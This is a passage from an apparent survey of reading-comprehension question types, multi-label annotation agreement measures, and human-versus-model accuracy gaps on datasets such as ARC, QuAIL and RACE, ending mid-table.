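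The annotators saw the answer before they chose the relevant sentences, so their labels cannot measure how well a system finds those sentences on its own, as Sugawara, Kido and colleagues acknowledge. They agreed on 90.1% of their decisions in a sample of 62 questions, although agreement is easier to reach when most skills are absent from most questions.

The list of skills has also kept changing, and *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) calls such definitions "often subjective and changeable". An earlier version had ten skills, including "list/enumeration", which 11.7% of a sample of MCTest questions required. The 2017 list renamed this skill "object tracking", and 6% of a different sample required it. A later list, in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (2019), has 12 skills, divided into reading and reasoning. That paper notes that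 it is hard to tell whether a question actually requires a given type of reasoning.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa (2021), in *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension*, offer a coarser division based on a psychological theory of how people read. The theory has three levels:

- surface structure, the words and grammar of individual sentences
- the textbase, a set of statements with local links between them
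- the situation model, a coherent picture of everything the text describes.

The paper's example is a passage in which a princess climbs out of a tower while her mother is asleep and finally goes into a forest. "Who climbed out of the castle?" requires only the surface structure. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" is meant to require the textbase, because the reader has to connect her escape with later sentences. But according to the paper, a reader might get it right just by looking for a place. "What would happen if her mother was not sleeping?" requires a situation model, because the reader has to imagine events that the passage does not describe.

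This division groups the 2022 types unexpectedly. It puts mathematical, logical, spatial and temporal reasoning in the textbase, and a text's theme and its author's attitude in the situation model. A model could therefore do well on numeric, logical and spatial/temporal questions without building a representation of the whole story. Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa think most existing datasets test poorly for such a representation.

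### Separate dimensions

Overlapping types are a problem only if each question has to go under one heading. Rogers and colleagues avoid this by describing every question along five independent dimensions. For the question about Mary Shelley's age, and a passage that gives the dates of her birth and death, the description would look like this:

- **Inference:** the reasoning is deductive, because the dates settle her age.
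- **Retrieval:** the answer depends on two facts, and the reader has to find both in the passage.
- **Interpreting and manipulating input:** the reader understands the dates as numbers and subtracts one from the other.
- **World modelling:** the reader places her birth and death in time.
- **Multi-step reasoning:** the reader has to combine several of these steps.

A question that requires subtracting one date from another can be both numeric and temporal, since those descriptions belong to different dimensions. A researcher could compare it with a question that needs the same subtraction but doesn't involve time. If a model failed only on the question about dates, arithmetic would be an unlikely explanation.

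The inference dimension covers how strongly the passage supports the answer, which the other schemes mostly leave out. In deductive reasoning, the answer must be true if the passage is, while in inductive reasoning the passage only makes it likely. Rogers and colleagues note that temporal questions can be of either kind. If a story says that the rain began as Will left the store and stopped before he got home, it must have rained during his walk. If the story says only that he heard thunder at the store and arrived home wet, rain on the way is a good guess, but he might have fallen into a pond. Both versions support the same answer to "When did it start to rain?", and the question would count as temporal under the 2022 list in either case.

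The distinction matters outside tests, where people need to know how a system reasons from incomplete information. Rogers and colleagues say that researchers have paid less attention to inference than to the other dimensions, perhaps because labelling it takes the most specialist knowledge. Their survey groups datasets by the taxonomy but does not report models' scores on each dimension.

Even a detailed description of this kind assumes that a model answers a question the way a person would. Suppose a question seems to test whether the reader can work out who "she" refers to, but it contains a word that usually appears in the dataset when the first option is correct. A model trained on that dataset could learn to pick the first option without working out the pronoun. Rogers and colleagues conclude that the skill a model needs depends on the whole dataset as well as the question.

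## Several labels for one question

If each question may have only one label, an annotator labeling "How long did the crossing take?" has to leave out either the arithmetic or the timing. Multi-label annotation avoids this, but it needs rules for how many labels to allow, whether annotators should rank them, and which label to use when a later analysis allows only one.

### Rules for assigning labels

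Sugawara and colleagues had few such rules for the 980 questions they labelled in 2022, and they did not rank the labels. They sampled 70 questions for each combination of seven passage sources and two collection methods. They gave one label to 868 questions, two labels to 110 and three labels to 2, an average of 1.12 labels per question. *Beat the AI* (2020), whose approach they followed, had set a limit of three labels per question, which would have made no difference here.

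The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators, so readers can't tell how often a second person would have chosen the same labels. Even a high figure would be hard to interpret, because the highlighted telltale words would steer both people toward the same choice. When "if" is highlighted as a sign of a logical question, for example, both will probably choose "logical".

Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) used much stricter rules in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*. ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, is a dataset of multiple-choice science questions from school exams. The questions come without a passage, but the annotators could search a large collection of sentences for relevant facts. At least three of the ten annotators labeled each of 192 questions, choosing from seven types of knowledge and nine types of reasoning.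 They ranked their labels by importance and used an average of 1.42 knowledge labels and 1.7 reasoning labels per question.

Two of the nine reasoning labels would fit almost any question: linguistic matching, which means lining up the question with a sentence found by searching, and multi-hop reasoning, which means combining at least two facts. Annotators therefore had to put any other suitable label first. A question that needs both a formula and some matching is labelled "algebraic, linguistic". This rule spreads the questions more evenly over the labels, but it also affects what the scores measure. If a model misreads the wording of a physics question and so picks the wrong formula, its algebraic score falls.

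No rule about order can help when the reasoning depends on which facts the reader has. One ARC question asks how giant redwoods change energy, and the answer is that they turn solar energy into chemical energy. A reader who finds a sentence saying that trees do this only has to match words, but one who finds a sentence saying that plants do it must also know that trees are plants, which makes the question multi-hop. Boratko and colleagues tried to standardize the available facts by asking what reasoning a competent student with access to Wikipedia would need, but Wikipedia could easily contain both sentences. Reading tests have less of this problem because every reader has the same passage, though a passage can also support an answer in two places.

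### A kappa outside its possible range

Annotators sometimes choose the same label by luck, so the raw rate of agreement makes them look more consistent than they are. Kappa is a common correction:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Boratko and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. In this version, observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label. Chance agreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from everyone's choices are the same, which is the sum of the squared shares of the labels. Because Fleiss' kappa allows only one label per annotator for each question, they used only the label each annotator put first.

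They reported a kappa of 0.342 for the knowledge labels and −0.683 for the reasoning labels, and concluded that annotators agreed about reasoning no more than would be expected by chance. All annotators chose the same first reasoning label for only 27 of the 192 questions, compared with 64 for knowledge.

The figure of −0.683 cannot be right. For each label, the paper also lists how many questions had at least one annotator choose it first, how many had a majority do so, and how many had all annotators do so. These counts are enough to recalculate both kappas, assuming that each question had three annotators and the majority counts include the unanimous ones. A label's three counts then add up to the number of times annotators chose it first.

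| | Knowledge labels | Reasoning labels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where all three agree | 64 | 27 |
| Questions where exactly two agree | 94 | 111 |
| Questions where all three differ | 34 | 54 |
| Observed agreement between pairs | 0.497 | 0.333 |
| Chance agreement | 0.235 | 0.151 |
| Kappa, recalculated | 0.342 | 0.215 |
| Kappa, as printed | 0.342 | −0.683 |

For the reasoning labels, all three pairs of labels agree on each of the 27 unanimous questions, and one pair of the three agrees on each of the 111 others with a majority. Observed agreement is therefore (27 + 111/3)/192, or one third. Chance agreement is 0.151, so kappa is 0.182/0.849, or about 0.21.

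The knowledge labels are a good check on the assumptions. Their counts add up to 576 first choices, three for each of the 192 questions, and the recalculated kappa matches the printed one to three decimal places. The reasoning counts add up to 579, three too many, so the table probably contains an error, but one far too small to explain the difference between 0.215 and −0.683.

Even total disagreement would not produce the printed figure. If no two annotators had ever chosen the same reasoning label, kappa would have been −0.151/0.849, or about −0.18. Fleiss' kappa with three annotators can never fall below −0.5. It reaches −0.5, for example, if there are three equally common labels and the annotators always choose different ones, because chance agreement is then one third and −(1/3)/(2/3) is −0.5.

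The corrected value changes the paper's conclusion. Two annotators chose the same main type of reasoning a third of the time, about twice as often as chance would predict. This agreement is still poor for comparing accuracy by type of reasoning, because two annotators will usually put the same question in different groups. Boratko and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that counts any kappa above 0.2 as good agreement, which 0.215 would just pass. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, consider such universal cut-offs inappropriate, partly because the number of annotators and the frequency of the labels limit how low a coefficient can go.

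Some of the disagreement may be about order. If one annotator writes "algebraic, linguistic" and another writes "linguistic, algebraic", a kappa based on first labels counts this as complete disagreement. Boratko and colleagues suspected that this was common, so they also computed a consensus ranking for each question, the order that needs the fewest total swaps of neighbouring labels to match the annotators' own orders. Matching them took an average of 2.57 swaps per annotator for knowledge and 6.57 for reasoning, so the orders differed widely too. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the nine reasoning labels form 36 pairs that can be out of order and the seven knowledge labels form only 21.

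They then used the top label in each consensus ranking to report the accuracy of six question-answering programs by type. The accuracy figures for "question logic", a label for questions that make no sense without their answer options, cover 63 questions, but a majority of annotators had put that label first on only 33. The accuracy figures cover seven more questions overall than the agreement figures, which is too few to explain the difference. Many of the 63 question-logic questions therefore got that label as a compromise between annotators who did not agree on it. The same is true of multi-hop reasoning, which has 19 questions in the accuracy figures but was a majority's first choice on only six.

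### Comparing sets of labels

Comparing whole sets of labels avoids the problem of order. Suppose one annotator labels the ferry-crossing question {numeric} and another labels it {numeric, spatial/temporal}. There are several ways to score their agreement.

- **Exact match** is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 otherwise, so here it is 0.
- **Hamming agreement** treats each type as a separate yes/no decision and gives the share of decisions that match. The annotators differ on one type out of seven, so it is 6/7.
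- **Jaccard similarity** divides the number of labels in both sets by the number in either. One label is shared and two appear in all, so it is 1/2.
- **MASI** (measuring agreement on set-valued items) multiplies the Jaccard similarity by a penalty. The factor is 1 for identical sets, 2/3 if one set contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, and 0 if they share nothing. Here {numeric} lies inside the larger set, so MASI is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

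The table adds three more cases, and shows what happens to Hamming agreement if the list contains 13 further types that nobody uses.

| First annotator | Second annotator | Exact match | Hamming, 7 types | Hamming, 20 types | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| numeric | numeric | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| numeric | numeric, spatial/temporal | 0 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| numeric, logical | numeric, spatial/temporal | 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
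| numeric | logical | 0 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the annotators chose no labels in common, but Hamming agreement is still 0.71 because it counts the labels that both left out, such as factoid and author's attitude. With 20 types it rises to 0.90, because each extra unused label counts as another agreement. Jaccard and MASI ignore labels that neither annotator chose, so adding unused labels does not affect them.

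Whether to count it as agreement when annotators all leave a type unmarked depends on how they worked. Menzner and Leidner give the example of people looking at the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. They will all agree that it shows no other animal, so adding more animals to the list raises their agreement, but the increase is meaningless. Aircraft engineers going through a checklist of defects also leave most boxes empty, but each empty box means that an engineer checked for that defect. Annotators sorting questions are like the engineers only if they consider every type for every question, which they may not have done in the quick, keyword-guided labelling of 2022.

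### Correcting for chance

The 2022 counts show how high Hamming agreement can be by chance alone. The 980 questions and seven types required 6,860 yes/no decisions, of which 1,094, or 16%, were yes. Two people who said yes at random 16% of the time for every type would agree on 0.16² + 0.84², or about 73%, of their decisions. If some types were more common than others, the figure would be higher. A Hamming agreement of 90% would therefore correspond to a chance-corrected value of at most (0.90 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or about 0.63.

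Menzner and Leidner correct Hamming agreement with the same formula as kappa, but compare three ways to estimate chance. If *p* is the share of annotators' decisions in which they assigned a given label, the estimates for that label are:

- *p*² + (1 − *p*)², the pooled estimate, as in the 73% above
- 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives a coefficient called AC1
- 0.5, whatever *p* is, which gives a coefficient called PABAK.

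They average the estimate over all labels before applying the formula. This pooled version is almost the same as Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works with any measure of distance between two annotations. Researchers can therefore base it on Jaccard or MASI, which gives a chance-corrected score that ignores labels both annotators left out.

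The choice of estimate can matter more than the annotations. In the paper's worked example, three annotators look for 31 kinds of bias in four sentences from news articles, and they never use 20 of the labels.

| | All 31 labels | Only the 11 labels used |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Hamming agreement | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| Pooled coefficient | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| AC1 | 0.903 | 0.646 |
| PABAK | 0.828 | 0.515 |

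Removing the unused labels does not change the pooled coefficient. For a label that nobody uses, *p* is 0 and the pooled estimate of chance agreement is 1, so agreement on that label adds nothing to the coefficient. The same label raises AC1 and PABAK.

A high AC1 is also weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Given how often the annotators used each label, raw agreement in the example could not have been lower than 0.849, nor AC1 lower than 0.83. In simulations where annotators assigned each label at random 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while the pooled coefficient stayed near zero. Menzner and Leidner do not say that any of the three is always best, and they advise researchers to choose one before seeing the results. For question types, the pooled coefficient seems safest, because schemes often contain rare types and zero should mean that the annotators did no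 better than chance.

A single agreement coefficient for the whole dataset can still hide differences between question types. In the bias example, the pooled coefficient for individual labels ranged from −0.125 for political bias to 1 for faulty analogy. Similarly, annotators could agree well on factoid questions and badly on logical ones, which would make a model's score on logical questions unreliable even if the overall coefficient were acceptable. Studies that report accuracy by type should therefore report agreement by type too.

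In 2022, Marchal and colleagues proposed another approach, estimating chance agreement by simulation, or bootstrapping. A program repeatedly draws random labels, in proportion to how often annotators used them, and measures how well the random annotations match. The average match goes into the usual formula as the estimate of chance agreement. The method suits measures for which chance agreement is hard to work out directly, such as whether two annotators share at least one label. Sharing a label by chance becomes much more likely as annotators use more labels. With seven equally common types, two people who each pick one at random will match 14% of the time. If each picks two, they will share at least one 52% of the time.

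López Cortez and Jacobs (2023), in *The distribution of discourse relations within and across turns in spontaneous conversation*, applied this method to telephone conversations. Students labelled how pairs of remarks were related, choosing one or more of 12 labels, such as explanation or contrast. Observed agreement, based on shared labels, was 0.43. A simpler estimate put chance agreement at 0.11, which gives an adjusted score of 0.36. The bootstrap put it at 0.21, which lowers the score to 0.27. Another measure, which gives less weight to each label when an annotator uses many, gave 0.18. All three adjusted scores describe the same annotations, so an agreement figure for multi-label data means little unless the paper also states the measure and how chance agreement was estimated.

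Menzner and Leidner have two reservations about the bootstrap method. It estimates chance agreement by simulation, which is harder to interpret than a formula, and by design it ignores labels that no annotator gave to an item. Ignoring those labels is an advantage if annotators never considered them, but it loses information if annotators considered and rejected them.

### How overlap distorts accuracy by type

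Questions with two labels would complicate any comparison of types even if annotators agreed perfectly. Suppose people answer 95% of questions of each type correctly, and a model has the following results.

| Labels | Questions | Model's correct answers | Model's accuracy | Human–machine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric only | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |
| Logical only | 20 | 15 | 75% | 20 points |
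| Both | 20 | 9 | 45% | 50 points |

The usual method is to count each question under every label it has. The model then gets 43 of 60 numeric questions right (72%) and 24 of 40 logical questions right (60%), which leaves gaps of 23 and 35 points. Without the 20 questions that have both labels, the gaps are only 10 and 20 points. These shared questions are a third of the numeric questions but account for more than half of the numeric gap.

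Other ways of counting give other results, and one of them even reverses the order of the two types.

| How the shared questions count | Numeric gap | Logical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under both types | 23 | 35 |
| Not at all | 10 | 20 |
| Half a question under each type | 18 | 30 |
| As numeric, by a precedence rule | 23 | 20 |
| As logical, by a precedence rule | 10 | 35 |

Numeric questions look harder for the model than logical ones if "numeric" takes precedence, but much easier if "logical" does, even though the model's answers are the same in every row. Readers of a paper that reports a 23-point gap on numeric questions might therefore conclude that the model is bad at arithmetic, when it mostly has trouble combining arithmetic with an argument.

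The simplest remedy is to report the shared questions as a separate group, as in the first of these two tables. This shows at once that the combination is the main problem. Leaving the shared questions out hides the model's worst results.

With many types, the number of groups becomes unmanageable, and researchers can use regression instead. A regression estimates how much each label adds to the gap while holding the others fixed, and an interaction term estimates how much a combination adds beyond the sum of its parts. It also needs questions with neither label for comparison. Suppose there are 100 of these and the model answers 90% of them correctly, a gap of 5 points. The regression would then be:

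gap = 5 + 5 × numeric + 15 × logical + 25 × (numeric and logical)

Each label counts as 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Numeric questions add 5 points to the basic gap and logical questions add 15, so a question with both should have a gap of 25 points. The actual gap is 50, and the interaction term accounts for the other 25. Without that term, the regression would spread those 25 points over the two labels, which would bring back the original problem.

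Both remedies need far more questions than most studies have. An accuracy of 45% on 20 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 22 points. The interaction term depends on all four groups, so its margin is larger, about 31 points. An estimate of 25 points could easily be due to chance, even if human accuracy is known exactly. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take about ten times as many questions in every group.

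The 2022 study has too few questions with two labels to show whether a model has trouble with arithmetic, with time or with the combination. Seven types can form 21 pairs, and only 110 questions have two labels, so each pair has about five questions on average. To find out, researchers would have to deliberately collect questions for particular combinations.

### Who labels well

Labelling errors can also hide differences between types. Suppose a model's true gap is 10 points on one type and 30 on another, and the test has equal numbers of each. If annotators choose the wrong type for a third of the questions, regardless of difficulty, the measured gaps will be about 17 and 23 points, so the difference between the types shrinks from 20 points to about 7.

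An error rate of this size is realistic for untrained labellers. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, recruited 40 online workers, excluded one for nonsensical answers, and asked the rest whether each of seven questions was simple or complex. A simple question, such as "Where was Ronald Reagan born?", needs one fact, while a complex one, such as a question about the birthplace of the 40th president, needs several. The workers were right 67.9% of the time overall and only 51.3% of the time on one question, when guessing would give 50%.

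The participants had already spent four tasks answering such questions, splitting them up and putting the parts back together. They answered complex questions correctly 80.2% of the time when they had the relevant facts, and combined the partial answers correctly 97.3% of the time. So people can often carry out reasoning that they fail to recognise in a question. This is a problem for schemes that ask annotators what a question requires, because someone who can answer a question may still misjudge the reasoning it needs.

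People may also reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose a question asks whether Dara caught the ferry that docked at 11:05. One reader answers no because the passage states that Dara missed it. Another remembers that Dara took the next ferry and works out that it must have docked after 11:05. Only the second reader used the order of events, so the two could reasonably label the question differently.

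Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found this pattern in a related task, natural language inference. Annotators read two sentences, decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and explain why. A trained annotator sorted the explanations into eight categories of reasoning. When four people gave the same answer, the average agreement between their categories was only 0.76 in one dataset and 0.62 in another. Annotators also differed in the kinds of reasoning they favored. One of four annotators used background knowledge to draw an inference in 54% of explanations, compared with 16% and 20% for two of the others.

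The categories themselves were fairly clear. When a second trained annotator sorted 100 explanations from each dataset, kappa was 0.83 and 0.79, far above the recalculated 0.21 for reasoning labels on ARC. The comparison is rough because the tasks and categories differ, but it suggests that people can classify reasoning fairly consistently when someone has written it down, and that much of the difficulty lies in guessing it from the question. If so, some disagreement about a question's type reflects real differences in how people read, and forcing annotators to settle on one label would discard that information.

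Language models are a cheaper alternative to human labellers. Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, compared eight models with three experts at labelling true-or-false statements about passages from an extended version of the exam dataset RACE. One label was for whether a reader needs one sentence of the passage to judge the statement, needs several, or cannot settle it from the passage. The other was for how far the statement departs from the passage's wording. The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

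| What the labels describe | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the passage is needed | 74.8 | 87.0 |
| Distance from the wording, 3 levels | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Distance from the wording, 5 levels | 61.3 | 83.0 |

The drop at five levels occurs largely because the models were bad at noticing when a statement rearranges the words of the passage. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their first labels are scored against final labels that they helped to decide. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

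The models made the same kind of mistake as the online workers. In one story, Love asks Sadness for company, and Sadness replies that she needs to be by herself. GPT-4o correctly judged that Sadness wanted to stay alone, and used both sentences to work out who was speaking, but then labelled the statement as needing only one sentence. Qwen3-32B, a newer model, scored lower on all three tasks with its "thinking mode" on than off. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the labels call for fine distinctions more than for long chains of reasoning.

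Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used three models and a specialist in writing reading tests to label 750 questions from Norwegian reading tests for children aged 8 to 11. Each model sorted every question into one of three categories: locating information, interpreting and connecting it, or reflecting on and evaluating the text. If all three agreed, their label stood. The specialist decided only the 83 questions on which the models disagreed, which reduced the specialist's work by almost nine tenths.

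The method relies on the models not making the same mistakes. To check this, the expert reviewed 18 of the 667 questions on which the models agreed, and confirmed every label. That is encouraging, but with such a small sample, this result would not be surprising even if the true error rate were as high as 15%. The categories are also uneven, with 668 questions under locating, 66 under interpreting and 16 under reflecting. Someone who labelled every question "locate" would match the final labels 89% of the time. If just 2% of the questions under "locate" belonged under "reflect", the smallest category would grow from 16 questions to 29, which could change its average score considerably. The expert would do better to check a sample from each category than a random sample of the whole dataset.

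## Accuracy of people and models, type by type

Two experiments, from 2020 and 2022, compared people and models on a broad range of question types. Both found differences between types, but the differences depended heavily on how the researchers measured them, and the models tested are long outdated.

### Why a large gap does not mean a hard question

The human–machine gap is people's accuracy minus the model's, so it does not show how hard a type of question is for people. The gap is 23 points if people answer 98% of the questions correctly and a model answers 75%, but only 2 points if people answer 70% and the model 68%, even though the second type is harder for both. The gap is negative when the model does better than people.

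Researchers measure the gap between human and model accuracy because a model's accuracy alone does not show how much room it has to improve. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of getting online workers to write multiple-choice questions. UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, correctly answered 92.5% of the questions from workers with no special training and 89.8% of those from workers trained by experts. People also did worse on the second set, scoring 92.8% against 95.9% on the first, so the gap was about 3 points for both.

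Models also predict poorly which questions people find hard. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the difficulty of questions from a large-scale reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 predicted difficulty best, with a weighted kappa of 0.578. All the models had trouble recognising the hard questions, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for test-takers.

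### QuAIL

Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, chose nine question types before anyone wrote a question. Their dataset, QuAIL, has 800 texts of 300 to 350 words, 200 each from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. Online workers wrote 18 questions per text, two of each type. Each question has three ordinary options and a fourth, "not enough information", which is correct for the unanswerable questions.

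Fixing the types in advance gives each type about the same number of questions and each question a single label, but the types can still overlap. For example, a question about what a character believed at a certain moment involves both beliefs and time. In such cases, Rogers and colleagues kept the type the writer had been asked for. For three of the four genres, software also checked each question for keywords, such as "before" or "after" in a temporal question, so the types depend partly on wording. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 7–12% of the questions were of the wrong type and 11–17% had a faulty answer key, usually because more than one option was right.

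The table gives an example of each type, all about a story in which a beast bites a hunter called Ranur and the leader of the hunt then shoots him. The last two columns show how well two volunteers agreed with the question writers' answers.

| Type | Example | Agreement, all types mixed | Agreement, types separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What was the color of the beast's fur? | 0.75 | 0.82 |
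| Temporal order | When did the roar happen? | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Character identity | Who bit Ranur? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Causality | Why was there blood? | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Entity properties | What is probably true about the beast's bite? | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Belief states | Who was concerned about his companions' injuries? | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Subsequent state | After the end of this text, Ranur is: | 0.53 | 0.62 |
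| Event duration | Ranur probably died: | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Unanswerable | What was done with Ranur's body? | 0.25 | 0.83 |

These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, not accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with a model's accuracy. The survey by Dzendzik and colleagues lists human performance on QuAIL as 60.0%, which is apparently the overall alpha of 0.60 misread as a percentage. With four options, people would agree about 25% of the time by chance, so an alpha of 0.60 means raw agreement of roughly 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%. The same conversion gives about 82% for causality, 49% for duration and 44% for unanswerable questions. Each of these figures is based on only 20 questions.

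The last column shows the results when the volunteers answered the same questions split into two groups. One group contained the questions that the text answers directly (factual, temporal order and character identity) and the unanswerable ones. The other contained the five types that also require world knowledge. Agreement on unanswerable questions rose from 0.25 to 0.83. How hard a type is for people can therefore depend on which other types are in the test.

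Rogers and colleagues suggest that the volunteers treated world-knowledge questions as unanswerable because they didn't want to guess. This may explain the lower agreement on beliefs in the mixed test, but it can't explain the much larger drop on unanswerable questions, since someone who refuses to guess gets those right. Text Machine Lab's *Question Answering for Artificial Intelligence (QuAIL)* (2020), a blog post from the group that made the dataset, explains that drop better by suggesting that people may guess because they dislike admitting they don't know. Some questions in the mixed test did call for a guess, which would have made it harder to know when not to.

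### Three sets of scores for one model

The researchers trained several programs on QuAIL's own questions. One of them, TriAN, was a neural network that used ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Another, BERT, did not use such a database but had learned from a large collection of text. The paper gives one set of scores for BERT, and the blog post gives two more.

| Type | TriAN | BERT, paper | BERT, post's main table | BERT, post's comparison with people |
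|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55.0% | 55.8% | 59.6% | 60.2% |
| Temporal order | 55.5% | 52.9% | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Character identity | 53.1% | 46.2% | 47.1% | 59.4% |
| Causality | 60.1% | 67.1% | 61.7% | 63.7% |
| Entity properties | 45.8% | 48.8% | 55.0% | 48.9% |
| Belief states | 43.3% | 55.0% | 59.6% | 55.7% |
| Subsequent state | 47.5% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Event duration | 56.9% | 63.8% | 62.9% | 60.6% |
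| Unanswerable | 65.0% | 54.2% | 30.8% | 69.1% |
| All questions | 54.7% | 55.9% | 53.9% | 58.7% |

The post's two sets of results differ widely on how well BERT could tell when a text lacked the answer. BERT got only 30.8% of unanswerable questions right in the main table, but they are its best type in the last column. The post does not explain the difference. The main table may show a single run, since the leaderboard on Text Machine Lab's *QuAIL* page lists a BERT baseline with the same score on unanswerable questions and the same 62.9% on duration. The last column is probably an average over several runs.

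After publishing the paper, Text Machine Lab retrained BERT from eight random starting points and on eight divisions of the data. Changing the starting point changed scores by only 1–2 points, but changing the division gave standard deviations of 2 to 5.5 points. Scores on causality, duration and unanswerable questions varied most. The group decided that BERT had been unlucky on character identity and unanswerable questions in the published experiment, and warned against judging a model by a single run.

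The scores also depend partly on which questions happened to be chosen for the test. The paper's percentages are consistent with 240 test questions per type, which would give each score a margin of error of about 6 points. Most of the differences between types in any one column are therefore too small to interpret. But BERT scored above 60% on both causality and duration in all three columns.

Its score on causality may be partly due to how workers wrote the options. A rule that nearly always picks the longest option got 46.8% of the causality questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, apparently because workers wrote fuller explanations for the right answers than for the wrong ones. On factual questions, a program that only counted how often words from the question and the option occurred near each other in the text scored 57.5%, slightly above the paper's scores for both TriAN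 and BERT.

A model may also do well on unanswerable questions simply by favoring one option. One very simple program compared the average of the word representations in the text and question with the average for each option. It got 65.9% of the unanswerable questions right but only 22.1% of all questions. It seems to have chosen "not enough information" most of the time, whatever the question, which raised its score on unanswerable questions and lowered it on the others.

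Rogers and colleagues had a linguist rewrite 556 questions about 30 of the fiction texts to test how much the models relied on wording. The new versions shared fewer words with the relevant part of the text, and their wrong options were designed so that a model matching words would tend to choose them. People's agreement was 0.61, almost the same as before, but BERT's accuracy fell by 17 points to 36%. It fell by 39 points to 31% on beliefs, and by 25 points to 24% on temporal order, which is no better than guessing. The question types hadn't changed, so much of BERT's earlier success on these two types must have come from the wording.

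### The 2022 experiment

QuAIL's writers produced questions of assigned types, but Sugawara and colleagues let workers ask whatever they liked and sorted a sample of the questions by type afterwards. They collected 4,340 questions, each with four options and its own passage, and took equal numbers of passages from seven sources. The 49 workers had passed tests in answering and writing questions.

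Half the questions came from ordinary collection, in which the researchers accepted what the workers wrote. The other half came from adversarial collection, in which a worker tried to fool UnifiedQA and received an extra dollar for succeeding. A worker who failed three times could submit the question anyway.

Five other workers then answered each question. The researchers picked two of these answers at random to check the question, and used the majority of the other three as the human answer. A question counted as valid if at least one of the two checking answers matched the writer's (90.3% of questions), and as high-agreement if both did (65.7%).

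The model score is the mean accuracy of eight models: four copies of RoBERTa trained from different random starting points, and four versions of DeBERTa, a newer model of the same kind. All eight were trained on exam questions from RACE, not on the new questions. UnifiedQA was excluded because the adversarial questions had been chosen to make it fail.

The table shows the results for high-agreement questions.

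| Source of passages | People | Models | Gap | Gap, ordinary | Gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories (MCTest) | 95.8% | 74.7% | 21.1 | 13.5 | 28.3 |
| School English exams (RACE) | 94.9% | 76.1% | 18.8 | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Wikipedia, science | 94.4% | 78.6% | 15.8 | 8.5 | 24.5 |
| Graduate admission tests (ReClor) | 93.2% | 78.5% | 14.8 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Fiction (Project Gutenberg) | 90.3% | 78.4% | 11.9 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
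| Wikipedia, arts | 91.5% | 80.2% | 11.2 | 3.4 | 19.7 |
| Magazine articles (Slate) | 91.8% | 80.8% | 11.0 | 3.8 | 19.1 |
| All sources | 93.1% | 78.2% | 14.9 | 8.8 | 21.5 |

The largest gap between people and models was on children's stories, the easiest passages to read. It was almost twice the gap on magazine articles, and with about 400 questions from each source, a difference of 10 points is unlikely to be chance. Sugawara and colleagues call the variation between sources small and conclude that the source does not significantly affect difficulty, which seems too strong. Question type could explain the larger gap, because the children's stories also produced relatively many numeric and spatial/temporal questions.

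The gap is partly due to how the scores were calculated. People's score comes from a majority vote, while the models' score is an average of individual results. If three people are each right 84% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right 93% of the time. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the vote probably helped less than this, but it still gives people an advantage. The gap also depends on which models are included. The largest version of DeBERTa scored 84.3% on the high-agreement questions, and comparing people with it alone would reduce the overall gap from 14.9 points to 8.8.

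### What selecting high-agreement questions does

Keeping only high-agreement questions raised the human score from 87.4% to 93.1%. Selection and scoring used separate votes, but if two people answer a question correctly, three others are likely to as well. The models' score rose less, from 74.6% to 78.2%, so the gap grew from 12.8 points to 14.9.

The researchers left out valid questions that were not high-agreement. Based on the published figures, people must have scored about 72% on these questions and the models about 65%. Some were probably ambiguous or had the wrong reference answer, and removing them makes the test fairer. Others may have been good questions that were hard for people. The researchers can't tell the two kinds apart by checking votes, so the selection makes people look more accurate and hides some of the differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for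 models.

Selecting questions doesn't always widen the gap between people and models. Nangia and colleagues collected ten answers to each question in a sample, and compared scores on the whole sample with scores on the questions where the answers were unanimous.

| Question writers | Questions kept | People | RoBERTa | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
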